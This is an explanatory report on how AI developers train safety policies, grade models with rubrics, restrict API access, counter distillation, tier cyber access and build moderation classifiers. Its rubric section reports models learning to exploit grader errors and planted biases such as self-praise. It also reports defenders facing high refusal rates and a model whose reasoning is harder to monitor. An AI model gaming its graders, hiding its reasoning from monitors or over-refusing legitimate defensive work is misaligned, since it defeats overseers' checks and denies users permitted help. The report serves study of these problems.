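OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) announced a method for teaching safety policies to the company's o-series models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI first gives a model the prompt together with the relevant safety policy, and tells it to consult the policy. OpenAI records the reasoning and the answer, and uses a judge model to discard unsafe examples. It then removes the policy from the prompt and trains the model to produce the same reasoning and answer, so that the model learns to recall the policy. In the reinforcement learning that follows, a judge scores the model's answers against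 the policy, as BlueDot's explainer, *Deliberative alignment*, describes.

A model that can recall a policy may be able to apply it to requests unlike any in its training, but it can still misjudge what the user wants. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's o3 model a technical question about remotely igniting a material used in fireworks, and it answered in full. When they asked for the same information more bluntly, it refused.

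OpenAI changed the reward for GPT-5 to concentrate on what the answer contains. The policy still enters the first stage of training as in deliberative alignment, but the model learns to choose between a direct answer, a "safe completion" that stays at a general level, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. In reinforcement learning, one reward model scores the answer's safety $s$ against the policy and another scores its helpfulness $h$, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

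$$r = h \cdot s.$$

A detailed and dangerous answer with $h = 1$ and $s = 0$ gets a reward of 0. A safe refusal with no further help might have $h = 0.1$ and get 0.1, while a refusal that offers useful alternatives might get 0.5. A borderline answer with $h = 1$ and $s = 0.5$ also gets 0.5, so helpfulness can still make up for some loss of safety. In the sum used by Mu and colleagues, a high enough helpfulness score could outweigh the safety penalty, whereas the product is always 0 when $s = 0$.

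To test the change, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. On about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT, the version trained on safe completions was safer than the refusal-trained version when the user's intent was unclear, and about as safe overall when the intent was clearly benign or malicious. It was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit activities. In a separate evaluation on 2,000 prompts, human reviewers rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

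In the automatic test, helpfulness improved most on malicious prompts, by more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of this gain comes from the scale, which gives a plain refusal the lowest score. The reviewers' preference is better evidence because they judged for themselves, without seeing OpenAI's policy.

OpenAI's released models differed more. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But GPT-5 was also newer and more capable. In the controlled comparison on the same prompts, the two models compared were equally safe, and the one trained on safe completions was more helpful.

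### Rules for subjective qualities

Rules are easier to write for an apology than for a good essay, as OpenAI acknowledges in *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, a post about the work by Mu and colleagues. The post suggests dividing the task, so that rules could forbid slang, for example, while human feedback judges whether the essay is coherent. OpenAI said it had also used rule-based rewards for GPT-4o mini.

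Wang and Xiong (2025), in *AUTORULE*, tried to extract rules for subjective qualities from people's and models' preferences. They showed a reasoning model pairs of answers and asked it to explain why one had been preferred. The model turned its explanations into rules and merged the duplicates, which left only 1–2% of the original list. During training, a small grader checked each answer against every rule. They scaled the share of rules that the answer satisfied and added it to the ordinary reward.

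On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a language model compares answers, the resulting model beat GPT-4 in 21.6% of comparisons after a correction for length, compared with 16.8% for the best model trained without the rules. On a test closer to the training data, the gain was much smaller, from 76.1% to 77.2%. The rules also seemed to make the model exploit the reward model less over longer training. However, the grader was not entirely consistent. When Wang and Xiong asked it the same question 100 times, it gave its more common answer about 83% of the time on average.

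OpenAI has described a related method on its alignment blog. A language model proposes rubrics and a judge applies them. The language model is rewarded when the resulting judgements agree with those of a reward model trained on users' preferences. This could turn a vague preference into criteria people can read and question. But a rubric learned from users who like flattery may well reward flattery, and people would have to notice the faulty criterion and remove it.

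### Models that learn to satisfy the grader

A written rule only estimates what the developer wants. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) examines two ways a model can exploit such rules. The grader can misapply a good rule, or it can correctly apply a rule that leaves out something important.

Researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters to answer medical and scientific questions, grading its answers against a list of criteria for each question. In some runs the grader was GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with a panel of three leading models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. In others it was the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with the panel on 92% of both. Every 25 training steps, the researchers counted how often all three panel models rejected the credit that the model had newly gained.

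With the weaker grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, as the model increasingly learned to exploit the grader's mistakes. With the stronger grader, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow. On a medical test outside the training data, the model's score with the weaker grader peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while its score with the stronger grader kept improving.

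Both graders made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, though the weaker one made about seven times as many. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied a required statement without making it, or addressed the right subject but missed the specific point. A second grader added as a check might therefore miss many of the same errors.

Better grading did not make up for incomplete rules. In the medical run with the stronger grader, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when judging by the criteria, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when judging overall quality without them. Training had made the answers more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors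 or other faults, so the model could raise its score by adding material whether or not it was correct.

These results come from one training run per setting, and the language models on the panel may share some of the graders' faults. The results also concern only the quality of answers to legitimate questions. OpenAI's rules for hard refusals are probably less vulnerable to padding, because they penalize any content beyond the refusal. Safe completions may be more vulnerable, since their reward depends on a model's rating of how helpful the answer is.

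A model can also find a grader's biases without being told about them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted one bias at a time in a grader, such as a bonus for certain words or for answers that praised themselves. They tracked the score with and without the bonus. In six of eight settings, the model learned to collect the bonus while the quality of its answers stalled or fell. In the medical setting, the model's test score was 42.8 before training. It rose to 47.4 after training without a planted bias, but fell to 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

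The model began exploiting some biases sooner than others. In instruction-following tasks, it began exploiting the bonus for certain words at about step 116, but the bonus for self-praise only at about step 478. Early in training, the favoured words had appeared slightly more often in good answers, so ordinary learning had encouraged them, while self-praise had appeared more often in poor answers. A short trial run could therefore miss a bias that the model exploits only later in training.

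Researchers have begun to test remedies. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, hide a random part of the rubric at each training step, so the model can't keep optimising against the same list. Hiding 30–50% of the criteria worked best and lowered the score on the full rubric only slightly. *RubricArmor* (2026) argues that such methods leave faulty criteria in place and proposes repairing the rubric before training. Random hiding is unlikely to fix the imbalance that Mahmoud and colleagues found, because if nine tenths of the weight rewards an answer for including more, most random selections will do the same.

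## API access: from GPT-3's private beta to the restricted models of 2026

The refusals trained into a model apply to everyone who uses it. By controlling access, a developer can treat a hospital's security team differently from an anonymous stranger, and can revoke either's access later. This works only if users never receive the weights, as OpenAI's releases of 2019 and 2020 illustrate.

### GPT-2's weights and GPT-3's service

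In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which wrote fluently enough for the company to worry that people would use it to write fake news. OpenAI trained four sizes of the model, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and released the weights in stages, from the smallest in February to the largest in November. This gave OpenAI and outside researchers nine months to look for misuse, but OpenAI could not withdraw the weights once people had downloaded them.

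Limiting model size was also a crude way to control how people used GPT-2. Shevlane points out in *Structured Access* (2022) that the smaller models were worse at everything, including harmless tasks.

In June 2020, OpenAI opened a private beta of an API for GPT-3 and kept the model's weights on its own computers. Approved users sent in text and received the model's continuation. OpenAI had commercial reasons for this, but it also feared that people would use an openly released model to mass-produce disinformation.

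Outside developers needed OpenAI's approval to build an application on GPT-3. OpenAI considered some uses generally safe, such as picking keywords out of a passage, and prohibited others, such as spam. It judged sensitive uses, such as writing social media posts, case by case. It didn't want developers to build open-ended chatbots, though its documentation suggested that a chatbot limited to mathematics would probably be acceptable. A developer could build one by placing each user's question below a few examples, including one in which the chatbot declines to answer a question about an election. Because the prompts passed through OpenAI's computers, the company could in principle notice if the developer later removed the limit to mathematics.

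In November 2022 OpenAI released its own open-ended chatbot, ChatGPT. A company can relax the rules of a service when it sees a market as easily as it can tighten them when it discovers a danger.

### Shevlane's case for structured access

Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, argued that a model's weights are both information people can copy and a tool people can use. Publishing the weights gives people both, while structured access lets them use the tool without giving them enough information to build an altered version.

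Publishing some information and keeping the rest secret works for facts such as medical records, where a doctor can share one fact and withhold another. Shevlane argues that it fails for practical know-how, because no amount of information allows only the good uses. His example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot whose developers withheld the last piece of code needed to produce text because they worried about offensive output. The chatbot was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use it without restriction. Recipients can also pass information on, and developers cannot take it back.

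A service gives the developer much finer control. Suppose a developer doesn't want people to use its model for medical diagnosis. It could filter medical text out of the training data, but then nobody could use the model to study medicine either. With a service, it can ask applicants what they plan to do and reject those who want a diagnostic tool. It can log traffic to catch customers who lied, limit how many requests each may send, and suspend customers who break the rules. If the model still causes harm, the developer can change or withdraw it, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

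Shevlane calls these measures use controls. They must be combined with a second kind of control that stops users from modifying or reproducing the model, because someone with their own altered copy can ignore the rules. Researchers have tried to build such protection into downloadable models. One method encrypts the weights so that the model works well only with a secret key, and another makes the model stop working properly if the weights are changed. Shevlane considers this kind of protection difficult to achieve, since the user controls the computer. He thinks it is worth pursuing mainly for products such as self-driving cars, which can't depend on an internet connection.

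### Power, outside research and privacy

One objection to structured access is that it concentrates power in the company that holds the weights. That company decides who may use the model and has a commercial interest in the decision. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, much as governments forbid shops from selling alcohol to children.

He also doubts that publishing weights would spread power more evenly. Each user could do as they liked with the model but would have no say over what anyone else did with it. People who already have power may also gain the most. An employer, for example, can use AI to watch its staff, who can't use the same system on their boss.

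The second argument shows that open release might not equalise power, but it does not show that company control is better. The first depends on institutions that mostly did not exist in 2022. Governments have since become more involved. In June 2026, the US government briefly forced Anthropic to suspend access to its public Claude Mythos and Claude Fable models, according to *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, an AFP report in Hürriyet Daily News. The government then set up a process for vetting the most powerful models before release, but participation is voluntary, so companies still make most of the decisions.

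API access also limits outside research, because a researcher with only an API can't look inside the model. Shevlane suggests that researchers could send the developer a tool for analysing the model's internal activity, and the developer would run it and return the results. The developer could also give trusted researchers deeper access if they agreed not to share anything that would help someone copy the model. Both arrangements would allow useful work, but a developer could turn away its critics. Shevlane's proposed shared platform would deal with this better, because it would host many developers' models and employ experts to decide on access. It would also help university laboratories that can't afford to run their own service.

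Shevlane offers less on privacy. A developer can enforce its rules only by examining what customers do, and customers may type in confidential or intimate things. He refers to research on monitoring methods that reveal less about the user, but lists privacy among the questions still to be solved. Automated screening reduces how much employees need to read, but the company still receives every prompt. Running a downloaded model at home has the real advantage of avoiding this.

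### The abuse OpenAI expected and the abuse it found

OpenAI described its first experience of policing GPT-3 in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). It had prepared mainly for risks that research had pointed to, such as misleading political content. It later stopped hundreds of people and groups from misusing GPT-3, many of them for other purposes, such as writing spam to promote dubious medical products or role-playing racist fantasies.

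Later reports include a lot of ordinary fraud. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an investment scam that often targeted American men in their 40s who worked in medicine. The scammers replied to the men's social media posts about golf and used ChatGPT to make their messages more engaging and less obviously written by a non-native speaker.

Political manipulation also occurred. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes the company's ban of a group of accounts, probably from China, that had produced comments and cartoons criticising American technology policy and tariffs. The accounts had also used ChatGPT to edit work reports and help design social media monitoring systems.

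So OpenAI's early fear was justified but too narrow. But the company's reports cover only the abuse it detected, and skilled operators are probably the least likely to appear in them.

Monitoring is especially important for manipulation, because a single political comment is usually harmless and the harm comes from many accounts working together. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal duties on severe risks, says that monitoring after release may address these coordinated operations better than testing a model before release.

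### Banned users and new accounts

A developer can suspend an account more easily than it can exclude a person. The users behind the campaign on tariffs used virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location, to reach ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that a propaganda operation, probably Russian, had returned after an earlier ban. This time it was using ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video models.

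When a user spreads work across several companies in this way, each company sees only part of the evidence. OpenAI could see the requests for descriptions of video scenes but not the finished videos. If it bans the account, the user may be able to get the same descriptions elsewhere, possibly from an unmonitored open-weight model such as gpt-oss.

Users can also divide their activity among many accounts at one company. Just Security, a law and policy publication, reports that when Anthropic banned accounts that were collecting Claude's answers, others replaced them within hours. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed in unrelated requests to hide the collection.

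### Copying a model through its answers

Those accounts were being used for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers often distil their own large models to make cheaper versions, but an outsider can use the same technique to copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. Shevlane had anticipated this in 2022 and suggested limiting each user's number of requests.

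A limit on each account's requests does little against a customer with thousands of accounts. According to Just Security, the Chinese company MiniMax ran the largest of the campaigns, with over 13 million exchanges. If these had been spread across 20,000 accounts, each would have averaged about 650, which would look normal for a paying customer.

Prompts in a distillation attack may look normal. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* gives the example of a request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. One such prompt may be innocent, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts are suspicious. Anthropic therefore has to look for patterns across accounts as well as check each request.

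The copying can also be more sophisticated than collecting answers to imitate. Just Security reports that DeepSeek, another Chinese company, in effect used Claude as a reward model for its own training.

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published an advisory about Chinese companies distilling American models. It named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said the companies had obtained billions of tokens through millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. They accepted that distillation itself is legitimate but objected to coordinated extraction, misuse of accounts, and the use of proxies (intermediary computers that disguise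 where a request comes from).

The agencies also called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' strategy for developing models, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). This is much harder to establish than the copying, because a count of requests can show that a company took many answers but not how good its model would have been without them. On 30 September OpenAI followed with its own disclosure, listed on its *Security* news page as "Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign".

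American discussion of distillation has mostly been about national security. In April, the White House's science office accused foreign groups, mostly in China, of deliberate, industrial-scale distillation campaigns. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that distillation lets Chinese developers keep the gains from each generation of American models, just as AI is starting to speed up AI research.

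A company that trains a copy of another developer's model decides what the copy refuses, which classifiers it runs with and who can use it, and may publish the weights. The copy may well be weaker than the original, so restricting access still delays the spread of the original's abilities, but a developer can't assume that an ability it offers to millions of customers will stay on its own servers.

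### Fine-tuning as a service

Many customers want to fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. Shevlane thought a service could allow this if the developer vetted the proposed change and kept the altered weights. Fine-tuning is risky even with honest customers, because training on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, as Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023).

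When OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in August 2023, it screened customers' training examples with its moderation system and GPT-4. Screening can catch instructions for making weapons, but it can't be expected to catch harmless examples that happen to make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, since they contain nothing to flag. To detect that effect, the provider has to test the fine-tuned model, and OpenAI later added such safety tests to its service. If a problem appears later, the provider can still disable the customer's version.

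### OpenAI's access tiers for cybersecurity

By 2026 developers were using access rules to decide who could use a model's most dangerous abilities. Cybersecurity was the main test case, because a model that refuses to look for software flaws cannot help the people who have to fix them.

The models were improving quickly at capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that its models' score rose from 27% in August 2025, with GPT-5, to 76% in November, with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. These exercises have a known solution, so they can't show how a model would do against a well-defended company, but the increase was still a good reason to plan for stronger models.

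In February 2026, OpenAI began a pilot that strengthened the basic safeguards for everyone and gave trusted defenders fuller use of its models (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). In May, it also began a limited preview of a model specialised for security work (OpenAI, *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, 2026).

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), published on 10 August, divided approved defenders into two tiers. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* sets out the difference:

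| Tier | Permitted work |
|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Authorised defensive work with general-purpose models, such as finding vulnerabilities, reviewing code, analysing malware and checking that a fix works |
| Daybreak Red | More advanced defensive work, and offensive tasks |

Reports differ on how restricted Blue is. Infosecurity Magazine mentions "system-level safeguards", while The Hacker News (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that Blue access removes guardrails. Both may be right if OpenAI lifts the restrictions that hinder defensive work and keeps others.

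Over-refusal was one reason for the change. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had been getting high refusal rates from the leading models. If a classifier can't tell a hospital's security team from a criminal by their prompts, checking users' identities may allow a developer to help the security team without also helping the criminal.

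OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specialised model that came with the new tiers, to a group of trusted customers. According to The Hacker News, the model had found three critical vulnerabilities in a popular database, one of which could let a remote attacker run code, and more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system that could give an attacker greater privileges. These findings are stronger evidence for restricting a model than any practice challenge, because the flaws were in software that people use. They provide little evidence about whether OpenAI's vetting works, which depends on how often an impostor gets approved or an unauthorised person gains access to an approved customer's account.

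GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach OpenAI's "Critical" level in cybersecurity. OpenAI delayed it in August and released it widely in September, but did not make all its cybersecurity abilities equally available. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found Astra harder to jailbreak but, under some adversarial conditions, harder to monitor through its written reasoning.

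Better behaviour in coding tasks does not remove the need for access rules, since a criminal may want a model that follows instructions reliably. The difficulty of monitoring is more troubling, because an API service loses part of its advantage over released weights if the model's reasoning becomes a less reliable guide to what it is doing.

OpenAI takes precautions without waiting for proof that a model has caused harm. Under its governance framework, it treats the results of a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find ways to get more out of it. The company has sometimes applied the rules for a higher danger level only because it couldn't rule out that a model had reached that level.

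On 5 November 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber. The entry on OpenAI's *Safety* news page presents it as an advance in "aligned cybersecurity agents", so OpenAI was promoting the model's behaviour as well as its skill. Both matter when an agent carries out long tasks by itself. Vetting customers does not protect against an agent that attacks systems its customer never asked it to touch.

### Gemini 4 Argon: thirteen days of restricted access

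Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 but at first withheld it from the public, citing the risk of misuse by hackers. The first outside users were trusted defenders in its Fairwind Program, which Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* describes as open to selected Google Cloud customers, government agencies and security partners. Google also gave the US government early access.

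Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* says the company runs background checks on applicants' security history and ethical record. Accepted organisations must use phishing-resistant logins and may give access only to their own security, incident-response and penetration-testing teams. They must track what those employees do with the models, and may not share or resell access. They may analyse malware or simulate an attack with permission, but only for defence or academic research.

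These rules address several of the weaknesses that distillation exposed. An anonymous user can't open thousands of accounts, and each login belongs to a person whose employer is responsible for them. But Google still relies on that employer to notice misuse. Applicants apply through Google Cloud's sales channels, which gives some support to the concern that commercial interests will influence who gets access.

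Google supported the restriction with evidence of Argon's abilities. *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026) reports the company's claim that the model can find, confirm and patch critical vulnerabilities without human help. Argon scored 68% on CWE-bench, a test of fixing security flaws, and tied for first place. Wiz, a security company that Google agreed to buy in 2025, used Argon to find a critical flaw that earlier leading models had missed in healthcare software that hospitals around the world rely on. Google did not name the software or say whether anyone had fixed the flaw. Withholding these details protects hospitals but prevents outsiders from checking the claim.

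The results on finding vulnerabilities came from internal tests. In one, Argon probed live websites without seeing their source code and did better than Google's earlier 3.8 Flash Cyber. This is evidence of progress over that model, but weaker evidence of how much Argon would help attackers beyond what they could already get from other companies.

Before the wider release of Gemini 4 Argon, Google said it was strengthening its safeguards against cyberattacks and CBRN weapons and adjusting them in response to early testers. Internal and external red teams had tested the safeguards, and monitors could stop the model if its reasoning or actions warranted it. Schenck (2026), in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*, adds that Google had also worked to make the model harder to distil.

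Argon became generally available on 13 October. Google's chief AI architect announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers in *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that Google's Pro and Ultra subscribers could use it, as could developers who paid for the API. Schenck had expected the first public release to reach only subscribers to the more expensive Ultra plan.

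Thirteen days is very little time for a defender to find a flaw in hospital software, write a fix and persuade hospitals to install it. The period was more plausibly a final round of testing, in which people with a legitimate need for dangerous answers could show Google where its safeguards were too strict or too weak.

The lasting restriction is on which version of the model people receive. Google planned to give Fairwind's defenders and its own internal teams a version without cyber guardrails. Everyone else gets a version that, according to Google, refuses to write malicious code and asks for human approval when it meets an obstacle. As Oberoi points out, those claims rest on Google's own tests. Paying customers can now try Argon, so preventing misuse depends much less on who has an account and much more on whether the refusals and monitors work.

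## General moderation classifiers: OpenAI's moderation endpoint

Once anyone can pay to use a powerful model, the developer needs a way to find harmful requests among millions of ordinary ones. Many services start with a general moderation classifier, which scores text for common kinds of harm such as threats or hate; developers build separate classifiers for weapons. OpenAI has offered a general classifier to other developers since 2022 through its moderation endpoint, a free online service. A developer's software sends in a message and receives a score for each category of harm, and the developer decides how to act on the scores.

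### Definitions and labels

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) explains how OpenAI built an early version of the classifier. The paper defines five categories: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. It also ranks content by severity within some categories. Under hate, calls for violence are more severe than derogatory stereotypes, while neutral mentions of a group and hateful words quoted for comment are acceptable. The classifier gives eight scores, one for each category and one each for sexual content involving minors, threatening hate and graphic violence.

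Annotators labelled examples according to these definitions. Vague instructions produced inconsistent labels, so the team met regularly to discuss disputed cases and rewrote the instructions.

Almost every text is harmless, so an annotator who marked them all harmless would still agree with an auditor almost all the time. To check the labels, auditors therefore reviewed, in each category, ten texts that annotators had labelled harmful and ten that the model scored as probably harmful. The team also split the training data in half, trained a model on each half and used it to score the other half. If more than 30% of a sample of the texts where model and label disagreed were mislabelled, annotators relabelled all the texts with such disagreements.

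### Finding rare examples

Only 0.04% of the user prompts OpenAI sampled involved self-harm, and 0.017% contained hateful threats. Someone reading prompts at random would, on average, read about 2,500 to find one about self-harm.

OpenAI used active learning, in which the current model's scores help decide which texts people label next. Some texts were sampled at random, some had high scores for harm, and some had scores near 0.5, where the model was least certain. In a test, about 40% of the texts chosen this way contained something harmful, compared with 3.4% of randomly chosen ones. Threatening hate remained scarce, at about 13 in every 2,000 texts.

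Synthetic text filled some of the gaps. GPT-3 wrote the first self-harm examples from templates that specified details such as the narrator's age and the type of text. The team also made 69,000 examples to correct a bias in an earlier version, which had confidently classified the phrase "black women" as hateful. These examples attached insults such as "selfish" both to groups of people and to objects such as a black blanket, so the model would learn that neither the insult nor the group's name was hateful by itself. Adding a much larger amount of uncurated synthetic text made the classifier worse.

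Public datasets were also a poor match for OpenAI's traffic. They mostly contained short texts from sites such as Twitter and Wikipedia, while OpenAI's users sent long prompts. To reduce the mismatch, the team trained the classifier together with a "critic", a small network that tries to tell public text from live text. If $f_z$ turns a text $x$ into a list of numbers and $f_d$ is the critic, the critic's success is

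$$L_d = \big|\,E_{\text{public}}[f_d(f_z(x))] - E_{\text{live}}[f_d(f_z(x))]\,\big|.$$

The critic learns to maximise $L_d$. The classifier learns to minimise $L_c + \lambda L_d$, where $L_c$ is its error in detecting harm and $\lambda$ was 0.01. This pushes the classifier towards features that are similar in both kinds of text.

Markov and colleagues measured the effect by the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises precision and recall across all cut-offs. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores about the proportion of test items that are harmful. With labels only for public text, the critic raised the self-harm score on live traffic from 0.063 to 0.281. Adding the synthetic examples and 60,000 labelled texts from live traffic raised the score much further, to 0.621 without the critic and 0.632 with it.

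### Results by category

In September 2024, OpenAI replaced this classifier with one based on GPT-4o that can also score images in some categories. The table compares the new model's results on text, reported in OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), with those of the 2022 model.

| Category | AUPRC, 2022 model | AUPRC, 2024 model |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.970 | 0.950 |
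| Sexual content involving minors | 0.764 | 0.872 |
| Hate | 0.797 | 0.790 |
| Threatening hate | 0.727 | 0.711 |
| Violence | 0.737 | 0.875 |
| Graphic violence | 0.606 | 0.822 |
| Self-harm | 0.807 | 0.841 |
| Harassment | 0.619 | 0.832 |

OpenAI changed some definitions between the two versions, so small differences in score mean little. The large gains were in violence and harassment, while the score for hate hardly changed. The newer model also has categories for advice on committing crimes, where it scored 0.747, and for instructions on self-harm, where it scored only 0.673.

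A classifier does best when it is tested against the definitions it was trained on. In 2022, OpenAI's model beat Perspective, a rival service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, on OpenAI's own test set in every category where the two could be compared. On a set of comments published by Jigsaw, Perspective won four of the five comparisons.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a service handles a million messages, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate catches 95 of them. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,900 messages, which comes to 9,999. Only 95 of its 10,094 flags are right, a precision of 0.94%. For recall $r$, false positive rate $f$ and a harmful share $p$,

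$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,p}{r\,p + f\,(1-p)}.$$

If half the messages were harmful, the same classifier would have a precision of 99%. A test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items can therefore make a classifier look far more precise than it will be on live traffic.

The figures below are invented, but they show the usual effect of moving the cut-off for the same million messages.

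| Cut-off | Recall | False positive rate | Harmful caught | Harmless flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 5% | 99 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| Middle | 95% | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| High | 70% | 0.05% | 70 | 500 | 12% |

Even at the high cut-off, about seven in eight flags are wrong, and the service now misses 30 harmful messages. For half of its flags to be correct at 95% recall, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one in 10,500 harmless messages.

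### What a flag leads to

With the middle cut-off, automatic blocking would stop about 105 harmless messages for each harmful one, which would ruin an ordinary chatbot. Having people review all 10,094 flags would be expensive, since it would take 168 hours at one minute per flag.

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual ways platforms use a classifier's score. A platform can show moderators the score as a guide, send them only the cases near the cut-off, or let software act alone, which Jigsaw advises against. The action can be milder than deletion, such as a warning label or a temporary hold.

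Another option is a second, slower classifier that checks only what the first one flagged. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's, it would keep about 90 of the 95 harmful messages and only 100 of the 9,999 harmless ones, raising precision to 47%. It would also process only 1% of the traffic. Real gains are likely to be smaller, because the two classifiers will probably make some of the same mistakes.

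### Precision in live use: the 2026 image classifier

In November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier for images of child sexual abuse, free to organisations it has vetted (*Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*). Services can already recognise known images by comparing digital fingerprints, but this method misses newly made images because they have no fingerprint on file. OpenAI (2026) published a model card, a document on how a model was built and tested, alongside the classifier.

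Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that, on images uploaded by users, the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. OpenAI also said that a flag was about twice as likely to be right. This follows from the first estimate, because finding the same number of abusive images with 52% of the flags multiplies precision by $1/0.52$, or about 1.9. These figures don't show the actual precision, which could have risen from 40% to 77%, or from 1% to 2%.

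Companies that tried the classifier early gave absolute figures. At fal, which hosts image and video models, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban. These rates can't be compared directly, because fal counted only high-confidence flags and a ban depends on a company's own rules. Neither rate measures how much abuse the classifier missed.

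The card shows that the classifier misses abusive images more often for some racial groups than for others. According to *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026), the main signal caught about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. If the test images are representative, a service using one cut-off for everyone would miss about 39% of abusive images of Black children and 10% to 16% of those in the other groups. Rodriguez and colleagues praise OpenAI for publishing the gap. Other makers of such classifiers publish no model cards, so outsiders can't tell whether theirs do better.

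*More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), by ROOST, which makes free safety software, adds that the classifier is weaker on images of the youngest children and that OpenAI had not tested it on video. OpenAI approves access only for organisations that can review and report flagged images. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* argues that teams without figures on where their classifier fails choose the wrong cut-offs and assign reviewers to the wrong cases, whereas teams with this information can send the images it handles badly to human reviewers.

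### Languages, dialects and quoted hate

Only about 5% of the 2022 classifier's training examples were in languages other than English, and OpenAI had not rigorously tested it on those languages. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) reports that the 2024 model improved by 42% on an internal test of 40 languages, and scored higher in Spanish, French and Chinese than the old model had in English. The score for Telugu, a language of southern India, rose 6.4 times. As the measure can't exceed 1, the old model must have scored below 0.16 in Telugu, so it offered very little protection in that language.

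Hartmann and colleagues tested five commercial moderation services between March and August 2024, just before this upgrade. On one collection of short, explicit posts, OpenAI's classifier wrongly flagged 41% of the harmless posts and missed 9% of the hateful ones. On a collection in which the prejudice was mostly implied, it wrongly flagged 9% and missed 53%. Implied hate may contain no slur, as in one example that linked people's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin.

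Part of the problem was the score cut-off for flagging text. On the implied-hate collection, OpenAI's classifier was right 67% of the time, but it scored a random hateful text higher than a random harmless one 81% of the time. The scores contained more information than the yes-or-no decisions used, so Hartmann and colleagues want providers to give better guidance on choosing a cut-off.

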